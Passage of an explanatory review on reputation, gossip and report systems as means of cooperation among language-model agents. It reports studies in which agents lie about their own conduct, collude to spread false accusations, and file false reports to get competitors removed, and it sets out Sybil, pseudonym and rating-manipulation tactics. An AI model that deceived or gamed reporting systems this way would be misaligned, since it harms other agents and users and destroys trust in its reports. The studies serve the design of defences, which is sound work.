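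Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Almost all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about bad recipients. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. Nearly all the models also judged somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. When the researchers told a few of the models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, those models moved towards image scoring, which is a poor choice if opinions are public but a reasonable one if they are private.

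### When opinions differ

Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about whether a recipient is good will also disagree about the donor, whether it helps or refuses, so each disagreement produces another. The observer who thinks the recipient is bad approves of refusing and disapproves of helping, and the other observer does the reverse. Under simple standing, they disagree about the donor only if it refuses. Under image scoring, their disagreement never spreads to the donor, because the recipient's standing doesn't matter.

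In simulations by Pires and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's norm deterred exploiters best when everyone shared the same opinions, but it was also the most fragile, and cooperation fell to almost nothing once individuals held private opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, sustained only moderate cooperation, but private opinions harmed it much less. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a more general theoretical result that no cooperative norm is stable under evolution if people's opinions are statistically independent.

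Gossip can bring opinions back into agreement, because people who hear the same reports tend to make similar judgments, but it can also make everyone agree on something false.

### Reputation on a shared resource

In the donation game, a donor can refuse one defector and still help everyone else. Someone who contributes to a public good or spares a fish stock can't keep free-riders from benefiting. But if group members also need one another's help in some other setting, they can refuse to help free-riders there.

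In *Reputation helps solve the "tragedy of the commons"*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested whether reputation can sustain cooperation. Students in groups of six alternated between rounds of a public goods game and rounds in which they could give money to another member, who received more than the giver paid. Contributions to the public good stayed high during this alternation, but quickly fell to zero when players no longer expected any giving rounds.

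The link can be so effective because even a small risk of being refused help can outweigh the gain from free-riding. In the three-player public goods game of the opening section, a free-rider gains half a unit by withholding a unit. If a helping round follows, with a benefit of 3 and a weight of 0.9, free-riding leaves the player worse off once the chance that it leads a donor to refuse exceeds about 19 per cent. The collapse at the end suggests that the students were contributing to protect their reputations and had not adopted a lasting norm of contributing. An exploiter who knows when the helping rounds will stop can therefore wait until then to free-ride.

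Wu and Silva studied reputation in Harvest, an orchard game in which agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes rivals. Ten learning agents rated the agents they could see. They gave bad ratings to any agent that took one of the last two apples in view or fired at an agent in good standing. Depending on the condition, they kept their ratings private, shared them with nearby agents, or shared them with all agents.

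Agents without reputations ended up collecting about 50 apples each per episode, compared with more than 110 in each of the three reputation conditions. Of those three, sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest harvest and made the apples last longest, but it also divided the harvest least equally. Wu and Silva suggest that when everyone knew of an agent's bad reputation, other agents repeatedly targeted it for removal, and it had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains without the added inequality.

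These results provide little evidence about whether reputation restrains agents rewarded only for apples. The program added each agent's reputation to its reward, so a good reputation was rewarding in itself, much as the guilty agents in Cleanup lost reward for being ahead. This bonus was based on the average opinion of all the other agents, even when agents kept their opinions private. The agents also couldn't lie.

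### Language models that gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip on language models that could lie and were told to care only about their own payoff. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient writes a short message about what the donor did, in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read.

Nine copies of one model played 36 rounds of the donation game, and each was the donor four times. A donor who helped lost 1 and the recipient gained 5, with a weight of 0.99 on the next round. The agents' instructions explained how to check whether a plan was an equilibrium. In one condition the researchers announced the 36 rounds in advance. In the others they said the game would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

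| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip, but all eight helped most of the time with it. Most of this effect disappeared when the models knew which round would be the last, as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues classify the last four models as reasoning models and argue that these follow the incentives more closely than chat models do. When they lowered the weight on the next round to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2 for these payoffs, DeepSeek's reasoning mode never helped and o4-mini helped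 1 per cent of the time. Kimi-K2 was an exception and still helped 52 per cent of the time.

This may help explain why reasoning models contributed so little in the public goods experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where agents' labels changed and so they couldn't build a good record. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, helped every time even at a weight of 0.1, which makes it easy for other agents to work with but also easy to exploit.

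A shared understanding of the gossip mattered more than its wording. Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Average cooperation across the eight models fell from 86 per cent to 43 when the agents were not told what the digits meant, but only to 77 when they knew that 1 meant approval. Cooperation by o4-mini was 98 per cent with the original messages, 20 per cent with unexplained digits and 99 per cent with explained ones. Removing the explanation of equilibrium reasoning hardly changed the average, though Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 Maverick became much less cooperative.

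Gossip also helped in a simulated market where six buyers reviewed six sellers, who could save money by supplying poor goods. When the agents used DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent, and buyers chose the more expensive customised product 95 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. But GPT-4o mini's sellers offered high quality only 13 per cent of the time even with reviews, and the group's total payoff didn't improve. In a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, gossip raised Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation only from 0 to 17 per cent.

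### Persistent defectors and colluding gossips

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others criticised it and helped it less and less as reports of its defections built up. Over eight rounds, an agent in a fully cooperative group earns 16 points, losing 1 point each of the four times it helps and gaining 5 each of the four times it is helped. A persistent defector earns 20 if all four of its donors help it, but only 15 if one refuses. Gossip therefore has to turn only one of the four donors against a persistent defector to leave it with fewer points than a cooperator in such a group.

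In a harder test, two colluders always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else of defecting. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. But the ordinary agents may still have been harmed, since the false accusations could have made them less likely to help one another.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result partly to agents checking gossip against their own experience. Agents who never meet the same partner twice can't directly check gossip about a partner, because they have no past experience with that partner. But an agent that helped and then reads gossip that it refused to help knows the accuser lied, and can discount the accuser's other reports.

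Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. The recipients still gossiped, but each donor could now publish its own account as well:

| Model | Helped, gossip only | Helped, with self-reports | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
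| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation in most models. But cooperation collapsed in three of the eight, where donors often refused to help and then claimed they had. One Qwen3 donor expected the recipient to report it truthfully, but reasoned that others might not know whom to believe in the first round. Qwen3's agents all tried to exploit one another, so they earned nothing, compared with about 11 points each under ordinary gossip.

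### Choosing partners by reputation

Agents that can choose their partners can also avoid exploiters. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gives agents this choice. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini describe each partner's reputation in words and score it from −1 to 1. They can share their opinions of partners with other agents, and after each encounter they decide whether to keep the connection. The researchers tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, an energy-saving programme that agents could join, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise.

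| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The percentages are rates of cooperation over the last five rounds. When agents already kept their own assessments, gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points, perhaps because each of the 20 agents soon meets most of the others. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left the defectors isolated. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, so agents would have learned more about whom to seek out than whom to avoid.

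RepuNet depends on a favourable starting population. Zhu and colleagues criticise it for seeding the group with altruists, and Ren and colleagues describe some of their own agents as prosocial and others as self-interested. The prosocial agents were not enough, since cooperation collapsed in the same mixture without reputations. But the experiment doesn't show whether reputation could start cooperation among agents that are all selfish. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work in which reinforcement learners with public reputations failed to start cooperating unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra internal reward.

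Cutting ties with an exploiter is also a weak defence when a resource is shared. Other fishers can refuse to trade with it or lend it a boat, but it can still fish in the same lake.

### Building credit before defecting

An exploiter can build a good reputation and then sacrifice it for a large enough gain. If every favour costs the same, an agent that prefers to help today will prefer to help tomorrow too, so it gains nothing by waiting to betray. It can gain by waiting when some favours cost much more than others. In the donation game with a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and γ = 0.9, a good reputation is worth about 10 from the next round on. An agent can grant small favours for many rounds and then refuse the first one that costs it more than 10. At γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 100.

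A good reputation is worth less to an agent that is about to leave. A fisher can take 10 tons a month for eleven months, keeping an excellent reputation, and then take 60 tons in the twelfth month before leaving.

The usual safeguard is to trust nobody with more than their reputation is worth to them, or to ask for a deposit that covers the difference. Both measures also restrict honest agents, who have to turn down large, profitable deals or leave money tied up.

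Agents can also exploit a long record if others look only at its average. Suppose donors help anyone who has helped in at least 90 per cent of past rounds. An agent can then refuse one favour in ten indefinitely, and will naturally refuse the most demanding ones. Giving recent conduct more weight makes this harder, but it also penalises honest mistakes more heavily.

### Discarding a bad name

An agent with a bad reputation may return under a new name. If others treat newcomers just as well as established members, a donor in the same game can refuse a favour, keep the 1 unit it would have given up, and come back with a clean record. The donor gains from this whenever a new name takes less than 1 unit to get.

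Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Their main remedy is for newcomers to accept worse treatment until they have established themselves. In the donation game, one refusal is enough to make changing names unprofitable, because a newcomer who is refused help on its first turn as recipient loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the 1 it saved by changing its name. Established donors must not lose reputation for refusing newcomers, so this convention also needs a norm that recognises justified refusals.

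Honest newcomers lose out because others can't tell them from returning defectors. Each refusal forgoes a net gain of 2. Friedman and Resnick proved that in large populations where members come and go and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium supports much more cooperation than this one.

They also considered charging an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers at once but keeps out people who expect to gain little from joining. Another option is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. Encryption can hide each person's identity from other members, but somebody must still check that nobody gets two pseudonyms.

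### Using many names at once

An exploiter can also run several identities at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. On the lake, a fisher who registers under a second name makes five fishers look like six. Each sustainable share falls from 10 tons a month to 8.3, and the fisher collects two shares, or 16.7 tons. The stock stays healthy and every name has a clean record, so nothing looks wrong.

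An exploiter can also use extra accounts to praise its main one. If donors require 90 per cent favourable reports, it needs nine invented ones to offset each true complaint. In the donation game, where refusing to donate saves 1, the exploiter still gains if each invented report reduces its payoff by less than about 0.11. ALIGN's two colluders also praised each other, but they couldn't create more accounts to add further praise.

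Requiring proof of identity stops agents from filing false reports under new names, but it reduces privacy. A group can instead give more weight to reports from members with good records, or accept reports only from people who have actually dealt with the agent. Reports from new names then count for little, even when they are true complaints from new members, which makes new members the safest people to exploit. Established members also gain influence over everyone else's reputation, and a few of them could collude to abuse it.

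### Spreading false gossip

An agent has an incentive to make a false report if it expects to gain more than it loses in credibility. Zhu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a liar loses nothing, because donors look only at an agent's record of helping. Some models also misreported events with no apparent benefit to themselves. In one ALIGN game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite publicly thanked a donor who had refused to help it, and in another, Qwen3 accused a donor of defecting even though the donor had helped it.

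Donors may have their own reason to accept slander. Under simple standing, a donor who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation saves 1 unit of payoff and keeps a good reputation. Selfish donors therefore benefit from believing an accusation whether or not it is true, while the victim loses future help worth about 10 units at γ = 0.9.

Agents can also learn what gossip to spread. Lin and colleagues developed a method that traces how an agent's actions and gossip change other agents' reputations, and how those changes affect the agent's own later rewards. They tested it on a single learner in a population that already followed a standing norm. The learner discriminated between recipients and varied its reports on donors with the situation, and earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have given it. This is encouraging evidence that a good norm can restrain a selfish newcomer.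 But the method improves gossip only for the learner's own benefit, so an agent using it would presumably learn to lie in a population where lying increased its rewards.

The best defence against false gossip is to compare several reports and stop believing agents whose claims prove false. This works poorly when each act has a single witness, as in the donation game, because others can't tell an honest victim who complains alone from a slanderer. If a group waits for a second complaint before it acts, one liar can no longer ruin an agent's reputation, but each defector can exploit two victims instead of one before anyone refuses to cooperate with it. Balancing these risks is harder when a platform punishes agents based on such reports.

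## False reports as a weapon against competitors

Gossip harms its target only if other agents choose to act on it, but if a platform removes any agent that is reported, a single false report can take a competitor out of the game. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language models would file false reports to remove competitors, then tried to design a reporting system that resists this abuse.

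### Three environments with a report button

The agents compete for 15 rounds in one of three simulated environments:

| Environment | What agents do each round | What they earn | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Each posts an advertisement for its own product | Votes from 64 simulated users, who each choose at most one post | Meta's advertising policies |
| Competing chatbots | Pairs answer the same user request | 1 point for winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies |
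| Fishery | Each catches up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The fish they catch | A United Nations code of conduct for fisheries |

In every round, an agent can also report others for breaking the rules, giving a short reason. If the platform removes an agent, that agent earns nothing from then on.

The fishery, adapted from GovSim, has 4 to 20 fishers and starts with 3,000 fish. The stock regrows fastest at 1,500, when it adds 225 fish a round. At that level, twenty fishers could each take about 11 fish a round without shrinking the stock. If each took 100, they would empty the lake in the second round of fishing. The marketing and chatbot environments have 16 to 64 agents.

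Half of the agents in each group are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad ones in two ways, both based on Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned some on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the three environments. Earlier research found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents in these groups got the same amount of fine-tuning, but on good advice and secure code.

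The other bad agents had no extra training, only one of three prompts. The mildest prompt didn't mention reports and told them to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints. A second added a hint that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and a third told them outright to use the report tool for this. Their good counterparts received a friendly prompt that asked them to follow the rules and report violations.

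At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. After each run, another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which agents had broken the rules. The researchers counted a report as false if this judge had not flagged the reported agent.

### Who filed false reports

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than their good counterparts in all three environments. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was also false. Compliant agents in those two environments disappeared nearly as fast as rule-breakers.

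Agents wrote down their reasoning before acting, and only bad agents described reports as a way to eliminate competitors. One decided to report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also privately asked others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor themselves.

In the fishery, by contrast, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what each environment rewards. Removing any advertiser, honest or not, frees up votes. With 16 advertisers and all 64 users voting, advertisers average 4 votes each, and removing one raises the average to 4.27. In the fishery, someone who takes 100 fish a round does far more damage than someone who takes 11, so even a selfish fisher benefits from reporting the heavy harvesters. The platform accordingly removed rule-breaking fishers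 faster than compliant ones.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing a restrained fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else. If twenty fishers share a sustainable catch of 225, losing one raises each remaining share from 11.25 to 11.84. A fisher loses nothing by reporting, so a fully strategic one would report everybody. The fine-tuned agents may have reported accurately partly because they could see one another's catches, and an excessive catch is easier to recognise than a misleading advertisement.

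Chance may also explain some of the difference. In a sample of transcripts, the judge flagged 31 per cent of advertisers, 56 per cent of chatbots and 55 per cent of fishers. A report against a random agent would therefore be accurate more often in the fishery than in marketing, but about as often as among the chatbots, where the bad agents behaved very differently from those in the fishery.

After early trials of the chatbot experiment produced few reports, the researchers added a reminder to think about both the leaderboard and whether the last opponent deserved a report. Good agents received the same reminder and filed far fewer false reports than bad agents, but the reminder may have led the bad agents to connect reporting with the leaderboard.

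### A fishery without fishers

The prompted agents showed nearly the opposite pattern. In marketing and among the chatbots, those told only to win filed modestly more false reports than good agents did. Prompted agents approached the fine-tuned agents' rate only when the prompt hinted at abusing the enforcement system. In the fishery, even agents told only to win filed false reports far more often than fine-tuned ones. They eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds, and the fishery broke down before overfishing could matter.

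Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents adapted their reports to the environment, while the prompted ones attacked indiscriminately because their instructions were so aggressive. Bad agents can therefore use the rules meant to protect a shared enterprise to destroy it, even when the resource itself is healthy.

The fine-tuning results were similar with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. False reports also increased with the amount of harmful training data. After 1,000 examples, neither good nor bad agents reported anyone. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, the bad agents' false reports increased, as did the good agents' accurate ones. The number of competitors made no clear difference. With 64 advertisers, removing one raises the average only from 1 vote per advertiser to about 1.02, but when reports are free, even a gain that small makes a false report worthwhile.

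The counts of false reports are probably somewhat too high, because an accurate report counts as false if the original judge missed the violation. A more capable judge reviewed the sampled transcripts and found violations by 13 per cent of the advertisers, 28 per cent of the chatbots and 37 per cent of the fishers that the original judge had cleared. Ye and Steinhardt note that their figures therefore understate rule-breaking. The agents' written reasoning is stronger evidence of intent, since it doesn't depend on whether the target was guilty.

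The study also measured reports and removals rather than earnings, so it shows that bad agents attacked competitors and that compliant agents suffered, but not how many extra votes or fish the attackers gained.

### Five ways to handle a report

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes any reported agent. One false report is enough to eliminate a competitor, so Ye and Steinhardt's next mechanism, Checked, adds a verifier. The verifier is a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that reads the rules, the target's visible actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation.

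A false report now works only when the verifier makes a mistake, but someone whose report fails loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If each false report independently had a 10 per cent chance of being upheld, an agent falsely reported once a round for 15 rounds would have a 79 per cent chance of being removed. The platform also has to pay to check every report.

Backfire makes lying risky by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. This quickly eliminates persistent liars, but it also removes agents who make honest mistakes or whose accurate reports the verifier wrongly rejects. If the verifier rejected one in ten of a good agent's reports, that agent would have a 41 per cent chance of being removed within five reports.

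RepVote replaces this all-or-nothing penalty with a record of each reporter's reliability. A reporter's reputation is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier upheld and f the number it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α = 2 and β = 1, so everyone starts as if they had filed two valid reports and one false one, with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target, the score resets, and the reputations of everyone who contributed change.

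A single report from a new agent can therefore trigger a check. If the verifier rejects the report, the agent's reputation falls to 1/2, and its next report triggers a check only if the target is already under some suspicion. Agents that keep lying lose influence, and the platform checks fewer of their claims. An honest agent that makes a mistake loses some influence but stays in the game.

An agent can still file valid reports to earn credibility for false ones, much as it can refuse one favour in ten and keep a good average record. An agent that files two valid reports for each false one can keep a reputation of 2/3 indefinitely. If it files one valid report for every two false ones, its reputation falls towards 1/3, but two such agents can still trigger a check together.

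EscRepVote makes laundering more expensive in two ways. It first gives each false report k times the weight of a valid one, with k = 3:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + kf).

That alone is not enough, because an agent whose reports are half false settles at a reputation of 0.25, however many it files. So the penalty also escalates. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

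ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Take an agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports. With equal weights, its reputation is 12/23, or 0.52. If false reports count triple, it is 12/43, or 0.28. With escalation as well, the 10 false reports count as 3 × 55 = 165, and its reputation is 12/178, or 0.07. The gap between the three rules widens as reports accumulate:

| Reports filed | Equal weights | False reports count triple | Triple and escalating |
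|---|---|---|---|
| 1 valid, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 valid, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Half false, in the long run | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that files 10 false reports needs 20 valid ones to keep a reputation of 2/3 if all reports count equally, 60 if false reports count triple, and 330 if the penalty escalates with each false report.

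Escalation also harms honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent's reputation eventually falls to zero if a constant share of its reports, however small, is false. If the verifier upholds nine in ten of a careful reporter's claims, the reporter's reputation is 2/3 after 20 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. A platform that ran for years would end up ignoring its most diligent reporters. It could let old errors expire, but then a liar who waited long enough would also regain its reputation.

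### Where each mechanism fails

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed as each run progressed. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. Higher scores are better, and a score below 1 means the mechanism removed compliant agents at a higher rate than rule-breakers.

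| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
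| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

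Naive did worse than chance in five of the twelve settings, including the fishery with all three kinds of prompted agent. Adding a verifier (Checked) improved the score in eleven settings. In the twelfth, a fishery full of agents told to abuse reports, Naive and Checked both scored 0.92. Checked did best against advertisers and chatbots told only to win, who filed relatively few false reports.

Backfire had the highest score in five of the six settings where prompts hinted at abuse or demanded it. Agents in those settings lied so often that their rejected reports exposed them as liars. But Backfire's 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbots was the worst score in the table. Against advertisers told only to win, it removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote, but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

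RepVote did best in the fishery with fine-tuned agents, where most reports were accurate and heavier penalties were hardly needed. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven settings and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. Backfire, however, did far better against chatbots told to abuse reports. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computing time than Checked in eight settings, but 71 per cent more with advertisers told to abuse reports, and up to 40 per cent more in the fishery.

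Small differences in the table mean little. Ye and Steinhardt later tested several values of k with half as many runs per setting. With k still at 3, EscRepVote's score went from 2.76 to 3.40 against fine-tuned advertisers and from 3.93 to 3.13 against chatbots told to win. Against those chatbots, it scored 6.61 with k at 5 and 3.64 with k at 7, a swing Ye and Steinhardt attribute to chance. EscRepVote's consistency across settings is better evidence for it than its lead in any one setting.

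A mechanism could also score well while removing only a few rule-breakers, as long as it rarely removed compliant agents. EscRepVote was sometimes slower to remove rule-breakers because it never removes agents just for filing false reports; other agents have to report them.

### A fallible judge and a single penalty

All the mechanisms except Naive rely on a language model, the verifier, to decide whether a claim is true. Reputation only determines whether the verifier checks a claim, so even a highly trusted liar succeeds only if the verifier makes a mistake. When it does, the lie counts as a valid report and improves the liar's reputation. The verifier also reads the reporter's reason, which gives a skilled liar a chance to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that attackers could target the verifier but did not test this.

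They also built each agent to be either good or bad for the whole run. The prompt they published tells agents that a report may get its target banned, but not that a false one may hurt the reporter, and agents never learn whether the verifier upheld their reports. The results therefore show how well the mechanisms filter out liars, but not whether they deter lying. An agent that knew the rules might stop filing false reports, or might build its reputation with 18 valid ones before filing two false ones. If it could register new names, each would start with a reputation of 2/3.

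Removal is the only penalty in these simulations, and it is permanent. A mistake therefore does the victim the most harm possible, and a successful false report eliminates a competitor. A platform could start with milder penalties, as the communities that Ostrom studied did. Ye and Steinhardt suggest limiting an agent's activity or suspending it temporarily, which would harm the falsely accused less but would also deter real offenders less.

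### Evidence from live platforms

No published first-hand account appears to document an AI agent on a live platform using false reports to remove a competitor. Some platforms do prepare for abuse of their reporting systems, though this is not evidence that abuse has happened. For example, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* sets out the rules of ClawHub, an online marketplace for add-ons to AI agents. Signed-in users can report listings, but anyone who abuses reporting risks action against their own account, and moderators can lift a hold once they confirm that it was a mistake.

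Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence of milder enforcement. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely to draw replies that enforced norms. *MoltNet* (2026) also found agents objecting to posts that broke a community's norms. Comments like these don't remove anyone, so a false one does much less damage than a false report.

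The closest evidence from a live system concerns ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that records the identities and ratings of AI agents on public blockchains. By May 2026 it held more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on the three blockchains they examined. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, without showing that they have dealt with it. Owners can still rate their own agents by opening a new account.

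The system can summarise ratings as a simple average and allows almost any number as a rating, so a single entry can ruin a good record. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Submitting a rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the blockchain. Users of the system can choose whose ratings to count, but Xiong and colleagues found no working system for judging the reviewers themselves.

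On Ethereum, 73.5 per cent of reviewers were flagged as belonging to groups whose accounts got their first funds from a common source. The share was 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. A common source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one service may fund many unrelated users.

For agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, Xiong and colleagues calculated scores with and without the suspicious ratings. On Ethereum, the suspicious ratings typically raised scores by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by about 9 points, but this comparison covers only 154 agents, and nothing shows that the reviewers were trying to harm competitors.

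Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every rating to a verifiable payment or task. A competitor could still buy a service just to rate it badly, but would have to pay for each attack.

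## Four remedies tested on the same models

The studies of contracts and reputation described so far used different agents in different games, so their results can't show which remedy works better. Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to make that comparison by testing each remedy on the same models and games. Besides contracts and reputation, they tested mediation, in which a third party acts for any player who delegates to it, and repeated play with the same partner.

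### Six models and four dilemmas

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and replaced the action names with codes such as A0 and A1. The models played one another in every possible combination three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Two of the dilemmas are the donation game and the three-player public goods game from the opening section. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Two sellers at $5 earn $5 each, but either could earn $6 by dropping to $4. Undercutting by $1 is also profitable when both charge $4 or $3, so the price falls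 until both charge $2 and earn $2 each.

In the trust game, an investor has already given a partner $1 and decides whether to hand over another $4. The partner's business quadruples whatever it receives. The partner chooses whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them all, without knowing the investor's decision. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If the investor hands over the $4 and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. Since a selfish partner never shares, a selfish investor keeps the $4, and both end up with $4.

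To compare the games, the researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates. Scores can fall outside this range. In the donation game, a player who defects against a cooperator scores 2, and the cooperator scores −1.

Without a remedy, the average score was 0.072. The five newer configurations nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80 per cent of the time. It scored −0.13 on average, while the others scored between 0.09 and 0.14 because they gained whenever GPT-4o cooperated.

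Earlier studies had linked defection to reasoning models, but here Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected. Because the models were instructed to get as many points as possible, these results show that current models can identify the selfish choice, but not that they would make it without that instruction.

### How each remedy worked

To test repetition, the researchers told the models that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. They actually ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight to match that probability. Models saw the last three rounds. The grim strategy can sustain cooperation in all four games at this probability. The trust game requires the highest probability, at least 62.5 per cent, because a partner who keeps everything gains 10 immediately and then loses 6 in every later round.

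To test reputation, the models met new partners at random in each round. In the basic version, they saw their partner's last three rounds. An extended version also showed how that partner's past partners had played in their own earlier rounds, and so on. A model can use this history to judge whether a partner's defection was justified.

A mediator follows a plan that everyone knows in advance and that depends on how many players delegate. Suppose that in the donation game it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The payoffs (the row player's first) are then:

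| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than acting alone, and if both players delegate, they cooperate. But a badly designed mediator can leave players who delegate open to exploitation. If it cooperates no matter how many players delegate, a player who delegates while the other defects gets 0.

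A contract in CoopEval assigns a whole number to each action. A player whose action has a positive number collects that amount from the others, and a player whose action has a negative number pays them that amount. The contract applies only if everyone signs.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, and then all of them voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random.

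### Why cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of remedy can support the cooperative outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. More exactly, if an outcome is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can achieve its payoffs. The proof uses the same threat each time, a return to defection:

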